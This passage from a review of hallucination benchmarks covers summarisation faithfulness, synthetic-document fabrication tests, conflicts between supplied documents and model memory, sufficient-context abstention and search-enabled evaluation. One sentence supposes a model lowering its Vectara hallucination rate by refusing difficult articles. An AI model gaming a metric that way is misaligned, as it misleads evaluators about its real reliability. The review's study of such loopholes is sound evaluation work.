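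The judges may also favour the style of models from their own families. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet no longer a judge, the two judges come from Google and OpenAI, so any such bias would put Claude and Grok at a disadvantage. The low scores of o3 and o4-mini suggest that this bias, if it exists, is not enough to give every OpenAI model a high score.

### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, has ranked models by how faithfully they summarize articles. The original test used 1,000 articles. By 2024 most leading models had hallucination rates under 5%, so their scores differed little. In late 2025 the company replaced the test with one of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex. One, for example, is a page from a technical manual that explains how a chip's input pins determine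 how it starts up.

The prompt is stricter than the one in FACTS Grounding. It requires the model to use only the passage, draw no inferences, and keep the summary within 20% of the passage's length. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The published rate is the share of summaries that fail.

When the new test launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25, although it had the best score on FACTS Parametric at about the same time. Evidently, a model that recalls facts well does not necessarily summarise faithfully. The higher rates may arise because models trained to reason draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids even when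 they are sensible, but the results do not show whether this is the cause. Rates were higher on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally rose with article length.

Unlike Google, Vectara leaves a model's refusals to summarise an article out of its hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing the difficult articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its launch ranking included only models that summarised at least 95% of them. It also publishes the average length of the summaries, which may help expose a model that writes very little. But it does not describe a check for vague summaries like the one in FACTS Grounding.

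The company has a commercial interest in the results, because high hallucination rates on the leaderboard are good advertising for HHEM and a hallucination corrector, both of which it sells. Its launch post ends by recommending the two products to readers who want to reduce hallucinations. The articles are private, which helps keep them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from regrading the summaries.

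Vectara's own research gives a more technical reason for caution. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces a different judge, FaithJudge, because the company had observed limitations in current detection methods. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) FaithJudge is a general language model that reads a few other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations, before judging the new summary. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), it agrees with human labels much better than detectors such as HHEM, which perform poorly on a difficult set of summaries from ten models. The commercial HHEM behind the new leaderboard may be better than the detector the researchers tested. FaithJudge is harder to scale, since people must first annotate several summaries of every article.

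### Documents about an invented world

Most documents in these tests come from the real world, so a model may have already learned some of their contents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) avoids this with RIKER, a benchmark about people, companies and properties that don't exist. A program fills a database with invented facts, then uses templates to turn them into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The documents are linked, so an agent who closes a lease in one may have a performance review in another. Because the program generates the facts, it can also produce an answer key, and grading doesn't need a judge model.

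About half of the questions in the main experiment ask for a fact from a single document, such as the monthly rent, and about 40% require the model to combine several documents. The rest are trap questions, which ask for information the documents don't contain. Some ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, using a name from the same list as the names that do appear. Others ask for a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The model should reply that the information is unknown or doesn't apply, and the fabrication rate is the share of trap questions it gets wrong. HalluLens uses made-up names in a similar way but supplies no documents, so the model can rely only on what it learned in training.

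Roig reported that most models fabricate more as the supplied text gets longer, but the evidence in this first study was thin. The 32,000-token set had only 110 questions, about 11 of them traps, and the fabrication rate rose between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens for just 13 of the 24 models tested at both lengths. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate fell from 40.9% to 9.6%, which Roig attributed to the small number of questions.

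The pattern was clearer in a much larger follow-up, which Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, published in March. It covered 35 open-weight models, with more questions at each length and four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Taking each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature, the rate rose between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens for 19 of 26 models, and between 128,000 and 200,000 for 9 of 11. Some examples:

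| Model, March 2026 | Fabrication at 32,000 tokens (%) | At 128,000 (%) | At 200,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | Not tested |

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next 80B did equally well on the shortest set, and the full gap between them appears only on the longest, where GLM 4.6 did far worse. FACTS Grounding and the Vectara leaderboard both stop at about 32,000 tokens, so neither would reveal a sharp drop like GLM 4.6's. A model could also answer questions from a document accurately and still fabricate often. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but got 53% of the trap questions wrong.

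The increase may come from the number of documents rather than directly from length. In the first study, the shortest set had 110 documents and the longest had 637, so a model had many more names and leases to confuse with the missing one. Some of the answers that Roig counts as fabricated may be real facts copied from the wrong document. The scores don't separate these errors from invented answers, but better document search would help with copying errors, while more willingness to abstain would help with invention.

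RIKER's documents are also simpler than most real ones, and the questions have short answers. Roig claims that a system that fails on synthetic documents will also fail on real ones, but doesn't claim that a good score guarantees success. The follow-up tested no proprietary models, and newer open-weight models have since replaced many of the models it tested.

### True claims that the document does not contain

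Suppose a news article reports that police arrested a woman after a child's death in Belfast, and a summary describes Belfast as a city in the United Kingdom. That is true, but it isn't in the article. Graders disagree about whether the summary should pass, partly because definitions of hallucination differ on such cases.

Ji and colleagues would classify the added phrase about Belfast's location as an extrinsic hallucination, but Bang and colleagues would not, because the phrase agrees with the training data. Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't count it by default. Vectara's prompt forbids the use of internal knowledge, so the summary should fail there. FACTS Grounding exempts claims that don't need support, so the judge must decide whether Belfast's location is information or just background.

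The example comes from FHSumBench, which Qi, Cao and colleagues built from existing news summaries to test judges (*Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, 2025). They left about a third of its 1,336 summaries without additions and added a short description of a person, place or organisation to each of the others. About half of these descriptions were true and the rest were false. In the false version of the example, Belfast is a city in America. The judge has to classify each summary as faithful, unsupported but true, or unsupported and false.

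Judges did badly at this in March 2025. Random guessing gives an F1 score of about 32%, averaged over the three groups. GPT-4o reached 46%, and the best result without retrieval was 47%, from the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B when told to reason step by step. Judges had the most trouble with summaries that were true but unsupported. Larger judges were not always better, as Qwen2.5-72B did not improve on the 32-billion-parameter version. These models are now old, and current judges may do better.

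Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes to find out why judges fail. In 19, the model classed the summary as faithful because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added phrase came from the article. In nine, it classed the addition as false for lack of evidence. In the other two, it reasoned correctly but gave the wrong verdict. The same judge may therefore pass an unsupported claim because it is true, or reject a true claim as false because it cannot find support for it. In either case, it has confused whether the document supports the claim with whether the claim is true.

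Separating the two questions helped somewhat. In the best method, the judge first checked each claim against the article, then identified what was missing and looked up background facts. This corrected 11 of the 19 cases that GPT-4o had wrongly passed as faithful and raised its overall score to 50%. Much of the background came from GPT-4o itself, because public database lookups failed for too many names, so the check was not fully independent of the judge's memory.

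FHSumBench is an artificial test. Every addition is a short description attached to a name, whereas models summarising real texts also add causes, dates and conclusions, which are harder to classify. Qi and colleagues also assume the news articles are accurate, so the test leaves out cases where the document is wrong and contradicts the judge's own knowledge.

A benchmark can record both whether the supplied document supports each claim and whether the claim is true, so users can choose which errors to count. A lawyer who wants a summary of a contract can count every unsupported claim as an error, since a true statement about the law may still misrepresent what the parties agreed. Someone reading a news summary may care only about false claims.

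## When the document contradicts what the model remembers

If a model reads that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 and then names Germany as the enemy, the answer may come from the passage or from memory. Researchers distinguish the two by making them disagree. They ask the question with no document and record the answer. Then they alter a document to support a different answer, ask again with that document in the prompt, and count how often the model's answer matches each source.

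### Swapping the answer in the document

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, formalised this approach. In their example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, and the model still answered "Germany". Their measure, the memorization ratio, is the share of answers that stay with memory:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

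Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that match the original and $p_s$ the share that match the substitute.

Suppose a model knows the answers to ten questions. When shown the altered documents, it gives the remembered answer to three questions, the document's answer to five, and something else to two. Its memorization ratio is 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%. The ratio leaves out the two other answers, which can mislead. A second model that gave three remembered answers, one from the document and six others would have a ratio of 75%, although it gave the remembered answer as often as the first. Researchers should therefore report the share of each of the three kinds of answer.

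The ratio also depends on which questions count. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, so some of the answers may have come from the passage rather than from memory. Later tests usually have the model answer without a passage first, which is a better check of what it remembers.

The 2021 study mainly tested versions of T5, an early Google language model, that the team had trained to answer questions from passages. One version, trained on real search queries, rarely gave the document's new answer more than half the time and gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. Another, trained on questions about news, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Larger versions relied more on memory. Training the models on altered passages almost eliminated their reliance on memory.

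Swapping a name can leave a passage that makes little sense, since the rest of the text may still describe a war with Germany. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, instead used language models to write whole passages supporting a false answer. Models readily accepted these passages when they were coherent and convincing. But when the models were also given evidence that agreed with their memory, they tended to favour that evidence. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts these two methods and the opposite conclusions researchers drew from them. The studies also tested different models, so the quality of the false passages may explain only part of the difference in conclusions.

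### FaithEval

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, extended the test to three ways in which a supplied text can let a model down. The benchmark has 4,900 questions:

| Set | Questions | Example | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | The question is about Dallas commuters in 2009, but the text has figures only for 2015 | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Two documents give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* | "Conflict" |
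| Counterfactual | 1,000 | The text presents evidence that wood is magnetic | The document's answer |

Only the counterfactual set is designed to contradict what the model remembers. Ming and colleagues took its questions from a multiple-choice school science test and had a language model write several paragraphs of false evidence for a wrong option. They instructed the models being tested to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

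GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a document. When given the false text, it gave the answer the text supported only 47.5% of the time, compared with 95% for people on a sample. Most of its other answers probably came from memory, given its high score without a document, but the 47.5% figure does not show how many did. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, the answers from memory are intrinsic hallucinations, even though they are true.

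These questions are a hard test of whether a model will follow the document, because few facts are better established in a model's memory than school science. The grading is also loose, since a response passes if it mentions the accepted answer. A model that wrote "the passage claims wood is magnetic, but it isn't" could pass.

On the unanswerable set, accuracy was between 13.6 and 68.4 points lower than with the original texts. Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, fell from 75.8% to 7.4%, even though its instructions were to reply "unknown" when the information was missing. Results varied even more between developers on the inconsistent set, where the GPT-4 models averaged about 89% and the Phi-3 models under 6%. Most models could answer from either of the two conflicting texts when given only that one, so the difficulty was in detecting the conflict.

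### ClashEval

A model could get full marks on FaithEval's counterfactual set by copying whatever it reads. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) counts copying a false document as an error. It also includes cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, so a model has to determine which source to rely on.

The benchmark has just under 1,300 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages, and the team then altered the answer on each page by varying amounts. They multiplied doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifted years by up to a century. Changes to a name such as Bob Green ranged from "Rob Greene" to "Blob Lawnface".

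| Model, 2024 | Only memory right: kept memory (%) | Only memory right: followed document (%) | Only memory right: neither (%) | Only document right: followed document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
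| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

In every case counted in GPT-4o's 60.8%, the model replaced a correct answer from memory with a false one from the document. Its memorization ratio is about 35%, compared with 65% for Claude Opus. But the two models were equally good at accepting a correct document, so Opus was not simply ignoring documents.

ClashEval reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, exactly half the figure in the table. The paper defines context bias as a share of the cases where only memory is right, but the reported number matches a share of these and the cases where only the document is right, with the two groups weighted equally. Overall accuracy is likewise the average of the table's first and last columns, which gives 74.3% for Opus, 61.5% for GPT-4o and 50.0% for Llama-3. A program that always copied the document would also score 50%.

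Models were less likely to follow a document the further it was from the truth and the more confident they were in their own answer. For each ten-percentage-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its closed-book answer, the chance that it followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Wu, Wu and Zou used this pattern to build a correction. They compared the model's confidence with and without the document, adjusted for confidence being generally higher with the document, and kept the more confident answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. With the published figures doubled as above, the share of cases in which it followed a false document fell from 61% to 21%, but the share in which it kept a wrong remembered answer despite a correct document rose from 4% to 17%. Whether the correction is an improvement therefore depends on how often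 the documents are wrong, and ClashEval deliberately contains far more false documents than a normal search would return.

Adding four related documents also reduced how often GPT-4o followed the false one, from 58% to 38% in that experiment. With the extra documents, Claude Opus followed false documents only slightly less often, and its use of correct ones fell from 90% to 78%.

### Newer models

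No one seems to have published a rerun of either benchmark on the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and models from the Claude and Gemini families. In one experiment, the prompt included a statement that the model had previously given a certain answer, followed by a document that contradicted that answer. Another experiment used a multi-turn exchange.

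| Model, May 2026 | Correct with no document (%) | Followed document, single turn (%) | Followed document, more than one turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Claude | 52.0 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| Gemini | 46.2 | 97.1 | 96.0 |

These rates include questions that the model could not have answered from memory, which makes them look higher than ClashEval's, but the effect is small in the single-turn test. If both columns cover the same questions, GPT-5.5 followed the document on at least 97% of the questions it knew, Gemini on at least 94%, and Claude on at least 89%. These minimums assume that every departure from the document fell on a question the model knew. Newer models may therefore defer to documents more than GPT-4o did, although the questions and prompts differ too much to establish a trend.

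These high rates depend partly on the prompt. When told to rely on its own knowledge, Gemini followed the document only 11.8% of the time. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had already shown the opposite effect in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, where earlier models followed a passage more closely if the prompt presented it as somebody's opinion and asked about that opinion. A conflict score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

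Conflict with memory may matter less when a model only has to put data into words. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (September 2026) gave models true, false and fictional facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for a written description. The main judge model, Kimi K3, rated texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large, but still under a quarter of a point. The researchers chose local facts because models are less likely to know them, so many of the false inputs may not have contradicted anything the models remembered.

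Any fixed set of altered documents will also become less useful over time, because facts change and later models may train on the test. *FutureBench* (November 2026) proposes a renewable framework for such tests.

### Documents that leave the question open

Retrieved documents often discuss the right subject without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for someone to give a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so a false document can be sufficient. A context that contradicts itself and gives no way to resolve the contradiction is insufficient.

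*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary by two of the researchers, illustrates the idea with a question about which laboratory housed Room 404, the supposed origin of the "Page Not Found" error code. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that the error can result from a mistyped address is relevant but insufficient. The judgement can be subtle. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it is enough if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

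Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. This method doesn't require the correct answer, so a developer could run the same check on live questions. On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, the model labeled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, even though the supporting passages come with the dataset.

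A careful model would abstain more often when the documents fall short. In practice, adding documents made models abstain less:

| Model, 2024 | Abstained without documents (%) | Abstained with documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 18.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |

Some of this drop is expected, because many of the documents contained the answer. Gemini's 100% is also suspicious, because a model that declines every question is probably reacting to its instructions, which in the document condition told it to rely solely on the search results. The results for Gemma, a smaller Google model, are a clearer warning. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The questions with insufficient context may be harder than average, but that is unlikely to account for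 a difference of 56 points.

Models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to facts the model had learned in training. In other cases the model guessed a yes-or-no answer, or combined a detail from the text with a fact from training. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose all of these correct answers. The team instead trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the model's confidence, and had the model abstain when the predicted risk was high. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Training small models to say "I don't know" worked less well. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 53.6% of the Musique questions before this training and 38.8% after it.

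Answers from memory also make these results hard to interpret. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) avoids the problem by using Wikipedia facts with sources dated after 23 May 2024, later than the training of the four small models it tested. Each question comes with either a set of passages that includes the answer or a similar set that lacks it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (October 2026) also pairs sufficient and insufficient versions of a text, some of them counterfactual. A model that answers from the false text in one version of a counterfactual pair should abstain when the other version omits the key detail. Giving the true answer from memory would count against it.

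### Reading the source from inside the model

A conflict test shows what a model does when the prompt contradicts its memory, but the model may behave differently when there is no conflict. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to identify the source of an answer without any conflict. Like Gekhman and colleagues, they trained probes on a model's internal state, but they used them to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory.

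To know whether each answer came from memory or from the passage, the researchers took names from Wikipedia passages and asked the model for each name in three ways, without showing it the passage. If the model succeeded at least once, they removed the name from the passage, so the model could only remember it. If it failed all three times, they left the name in, so the model could only read it. They then had the model complete a sentence that called for the name, and recorded its internal state. This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

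The best probe reached an F1 score of 0.96, averaged over the two classes, and was right 92% to 99% of the time on two other question sets. When a model drew on the wrong source, its error rate rose by up to 70%. Even when it uses the right source, a model can answer incorrectly because it misinterprets the passage or has learned something false.

The probe could be detecting how familiar a name is rather than whether the model read or remembered it, because the model knew all the names it had to remember and none of those it had to read. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording of the passages also gave some clues. The best evidence against both explanations is that the probe also worked on an existing benchmark of conflicting prompts, where it beat a probe built for that task. Brink and colleagues tried the method only on small models, however.

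Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025), in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, asked whether hallucination and knowledge conflict produce similar internal patterns in a model. They trained a probe to detect conflict in Llama-3-8B, using 4,746 pairs of original and altered passages derived from the work of Longpre and colleagues. The probe was right about 80% of the time. They then applied it to three collections of hallucinated answers. They also trained a probe to detect hallucination in Falcon-7B and applied it to the conflicting passages. They concluded that knowledge conflict cannot fully explain the internal patterns of hallucination.

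That conclusion is plausible, since a model that invents a bookshop may have no relevant memory to contradict, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The hallucination probe was right at most 68% of the time on its own task, so it was unlikely to do well on a different one. The two directions used different models. The hallucinations Llama read were written by other models. One of the three collections contains only hallucinated answers, so a probe that reported a conflict every time would score 100% on it.

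Some researchers have identified attention heads (small units that move information between words) that seem to favour either the prompt or the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which heads swapped roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly. This makes it harder to tell from a model's components which source it used, and it makes adjusting a single head an unreliable way to get the model to follow one source.

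### Should a model obey a false document?

FaithEval rewards a model for repeating what a false document says, while ClashEval penalises it. *Context-DPO* (2024) calls answers that follow a false text "faithful" and answers from memory "stubborn", but *RECALL* counts resisting false text as success.

The best argument for following the document is that the model often can't judge it well. The document may be newer than the training data. It may also describe a private contract, a proposed law or the plot of a novel, where outside knowledge is irrelevant. A model that overrides documents that conflict with its memory will override some that are right, as GPT-4o did more often after ClashEval's correction. The model's memory may also be inconsistent. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, argues that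 facts that change over time or that people dispute can be expected to leave conflicting versions in a model's memory. And a user who asked for an answer from the document can check that answer against it, but has no way to check a correction the model doesn't disclose.

On the other hand, people who ask for the maximum dose of a drug want the correct dose, even if the web page the model is given is wrong. They usually did not choose the page and may never see it. Wu, Wu and Zou point to Google's AI search summaries, which in 2024 included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found mistaken or satirical pages. If a model has good evidence that a dose is ten times too high, repeating it without comment could cause serious harm.

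Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether the user is asking about the document or about the world. FaithEval's instructions limit models to the supplied text, so it is fair to mark answers from memory as wrong. For an ordinary question with search results attached, the true answer is the better standard. The hard case is when a pharmacy's chatbot has been told by its developer to use only the company's documents, but a customer wants a safe dose and the document's figure looks wrong. A sensible reply would give the figure and warn the customer about it. Customers can be mistaken too. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues) studies cases in which the user's claim is a third source beside the document and the model's memory.

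Scoring the same answers under a different rule can greatly change how models rank. In the ClashEval cases where the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus ranks first of the six models, with 58.5%, if the true answer earns the point, and last, with 31.3%, if the document's answer does. GPT-4o moves from fourth to second.

A test-builder can avoid choosing between the document and the model's memory by leaving out false documents. *Thomson* (2026), an August report on a family of models, uses only FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent sets, on the grounds that lawyers need a model to notice missing and contradictory material. But this also leaves out the cases where a document can do the most damage. Another option is to accept "conflict" as an answer when the document contradicts memory, as FaithEval does when two documents contradict each other. However, this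 can lower accuracy when there is no conflict. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to questions with normal, consistent texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

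## Giving the model a search engine

People who ask a chatbot a factual question, such as who makes the Volvo B58 bus, rarely supply a page about the subject. A model with a search tool can look for one. It sends the tool a query, gets results from the web, and then answers or searches again. The results become part of the model's input, so it can still misread them or rely on a false page over a correct memory. It can also fail earlier, by not searching or by searching for the wrong thing.

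### Where a search can go wrong

Google's FACTS suite includes a test of this skill, FACTS Search. One of its questions asks which film written by the creator of the television series *The Sopranos* came out first. The accepted answer is *Grave of the Vampire*. A transcript, meaning the record of a model's queries, the results and its answer, can reveal where a wrong answer came from. The errors below are invented examples:

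| Step | Error | What appears in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model trusts its memory and names a later film | An answer with no query before it |
| Phrasing the query | The model searches for "first Sopranos film" | Results about the 2021 prequel, *The Many Saints of Newark* |
| Choosing a source | The model relies on a page about the creator's television work | A better page among the results, which the model ignores |
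| Reading | The model takes the top entry in a list that runs from newest to oldest | The right title in the results, but not in the answer |
| Stopping | The model names the first film it finds without looking for an earlier one | One query, then a confident answer |

A model can also stop searching too late, repeating nearly the same query until it fills its context window or gives up. A grader who sees only the final answer would mark all five errors in the table the same way, but a developer would need to fix them differently, since a better search engine would not help a model that never uses it.

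Questions that need several lookups give a model more chances to make a mistake. Another FACTS Search question asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years, which is 5821. If a model has an independent 90% chance of finding each year, it gets the total right 73% of the time.

### How FACTS Search works

Cheng and colleagues built the test from 1,884 questions, of which 890 are public and 994 private. They come in four sets:

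| Set | Questions | How the team obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that a single web search would not easily answer |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | A program replaced the name of an obscure subject with an indirect description |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini wrote questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page |
| KG Hops | 356 | A program chained lookups in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of linked facts |

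The second method, for example, turns a question about John Lennon's birthplace into one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. The *Sopranos* question comes from KG Hops. Three people checked every question, and the team kept it only if all three agreed that the answer was correct, unique, and unlikely to change within five years.

Every model uses the same search tool, the Brave Search API, and gets the same description of it. Otherwise, a model with a better search engine could outscore a model that searches more skilfully. However, the scores may not match what people get from a company's own chatbot, which may use a different engine.

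The team also filtered the questions for difficulty. The people who wrote the Hard Tail questions checked that Gemini 1.5 could not answer them even with search, and the team discarded any Wiki Multi-Doc question that Gemini could answer with ordinary web search. These two sets are therefore much harder than most things people look up. Finally, the team removed any question in the four sets that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search.

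### Why no question is certain to need a search

That last filter shows only that one model did not answer the remaining questions from memory. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a question is certain to require search only if the answer is missing from the model's training data and present in the search results. They did not try to meet this condition, because models differ in their training data and cutoff dates. Instead, they chose obscure subjects and questions with several steps, since a model is less likely to have every fact it needs in its weights.

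Asking only about recent events would not solve the problem for long. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge cutoffs of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The first two models would therefore need search to answer a question about an event in June 2025, but the third might not.

So a score on FACTS Search reflects both internal knowledge and search skill, and the balance probably differs between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets almost no help from memory on these questions because of the filter. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best score on FACTS Parametric, can very likely answer some of them without searching.

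### Abstentions and number of searches

The following results are from December 2025. The error rate on attempts is 100% minus the attempted accuracy that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Model | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Error rate on attempts (%) | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 14.5 | 4.28 |
| Grok 4 | 75.3 | 5.4 | 20.4 | 4.50 |
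| o3 | 74.8 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 4.64 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2 | 16.9 | 11.8 | 3.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 3.97 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 67.3 | 20.9 | 15.0 | 4.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 3.7 | 32.9 | 3.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9 | 12.6 | 26.9 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4 | 13.0 | 28.3 | 3.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 3.38 |

Of the 15 models tested, the five that averaged fewer than 3.7 searches were the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the four least accurate, so searching less was not a reliable sign of either skill or carelessness. Gemini 3 Pro may write better queries, or it may need fewer because it already knows part of the answer. GPT-4.1 searched least, rarely abstained, and got almost a third of its attempts wrong, which suggests that it often stopped too soon. The averages are not enough to explain either model's behavior, because a model that makes four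 searches for every question has the same average as one that makes none for half of them and eight for the rest.

Access to search also changed how often models abstained. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions on FACTS Parametric but only 22.5% with search, as expected if it could now find answers it lacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead rose from 5.1% to 21.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.9% to 12.6%. The questions differ, and the filter removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, so some of its increase may come from harder questions. A failed search may also be a clearer signal to abstain than uncertain recall. By contrast, Joren and colleagues found that adding documents made models abstain less, but their documents were often on the right subject, whereas a search can return nothing useful.

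### The same questions with search on and off

A better way to measure what search contributes is to ask one model the same questions twice, once with the tool and once without. The difference in accuracy is

$$A_{\text{on}} - A_{\text{off}} = G - L,$$

where $G$ is the share of questions that the model answers correctly only with search, and $L$ is the share that it answers correctly only without it.

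In one such pair, from Cheng and colleagues, Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of Wiki Two-Hop questions correctly without search and 38% with it. The eight-point gain could mean that search corrected the answers to 8% of the questions and made none wrong. It could also mean that search corrected 20% and made 12% wrong, in which case the models lost two-fifths of the answers they had right without search. Developers would need to respond quite differently to these two cases, so anyone who runs a paired test should publish $G$ and $L$ as well as the two totals.

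A paired test should also use questions that weren't selected based on results from one of the two conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash would score near zero without search on the final FACTS Search set because the filtering removed questions it could answer that way, and this would inflate its apparent gain from search.

With search, models can answer most of the short questions they miss from memory, provided a web page plainly states the answer. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly from memory. Fan and colleagues report 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview, a version that searches the web, and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. The two GPT-4o figures are not strictly comparable because the model versions differ. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, so scores have little room to rise further. The questions suit a search engine because each writer had to supply a link to a page with the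 answer. Wiki Two-Hop questions leave out the name one would naturally search for, which may be why search raised scores on them much less.

Search adds little where a model already does well from memory. LongFact, for example, asks for long answers on well-documented subjects, and the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on it was about 1% even without browsing. Fan and colleagues report this figure from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance document released with the model in August 2025.

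Developers' figures need some care because evaluation settings can change between publications. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September. Early copies gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and a copy from about two hours after the last of these gave 2%. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of available performance. The ratio between the two models' rates also changed, from about 2.9 to 4.7, so the apparent improvement depended on the version. A search-on figure from one version of a post therefore can't be usefully compared with a search-off figure from another.

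### HalluHard

The most detailed published comparisons of models with and without search come from HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026. Its questions ask for explained answers with citations, rather than single facts, to keep the test hard even with search.

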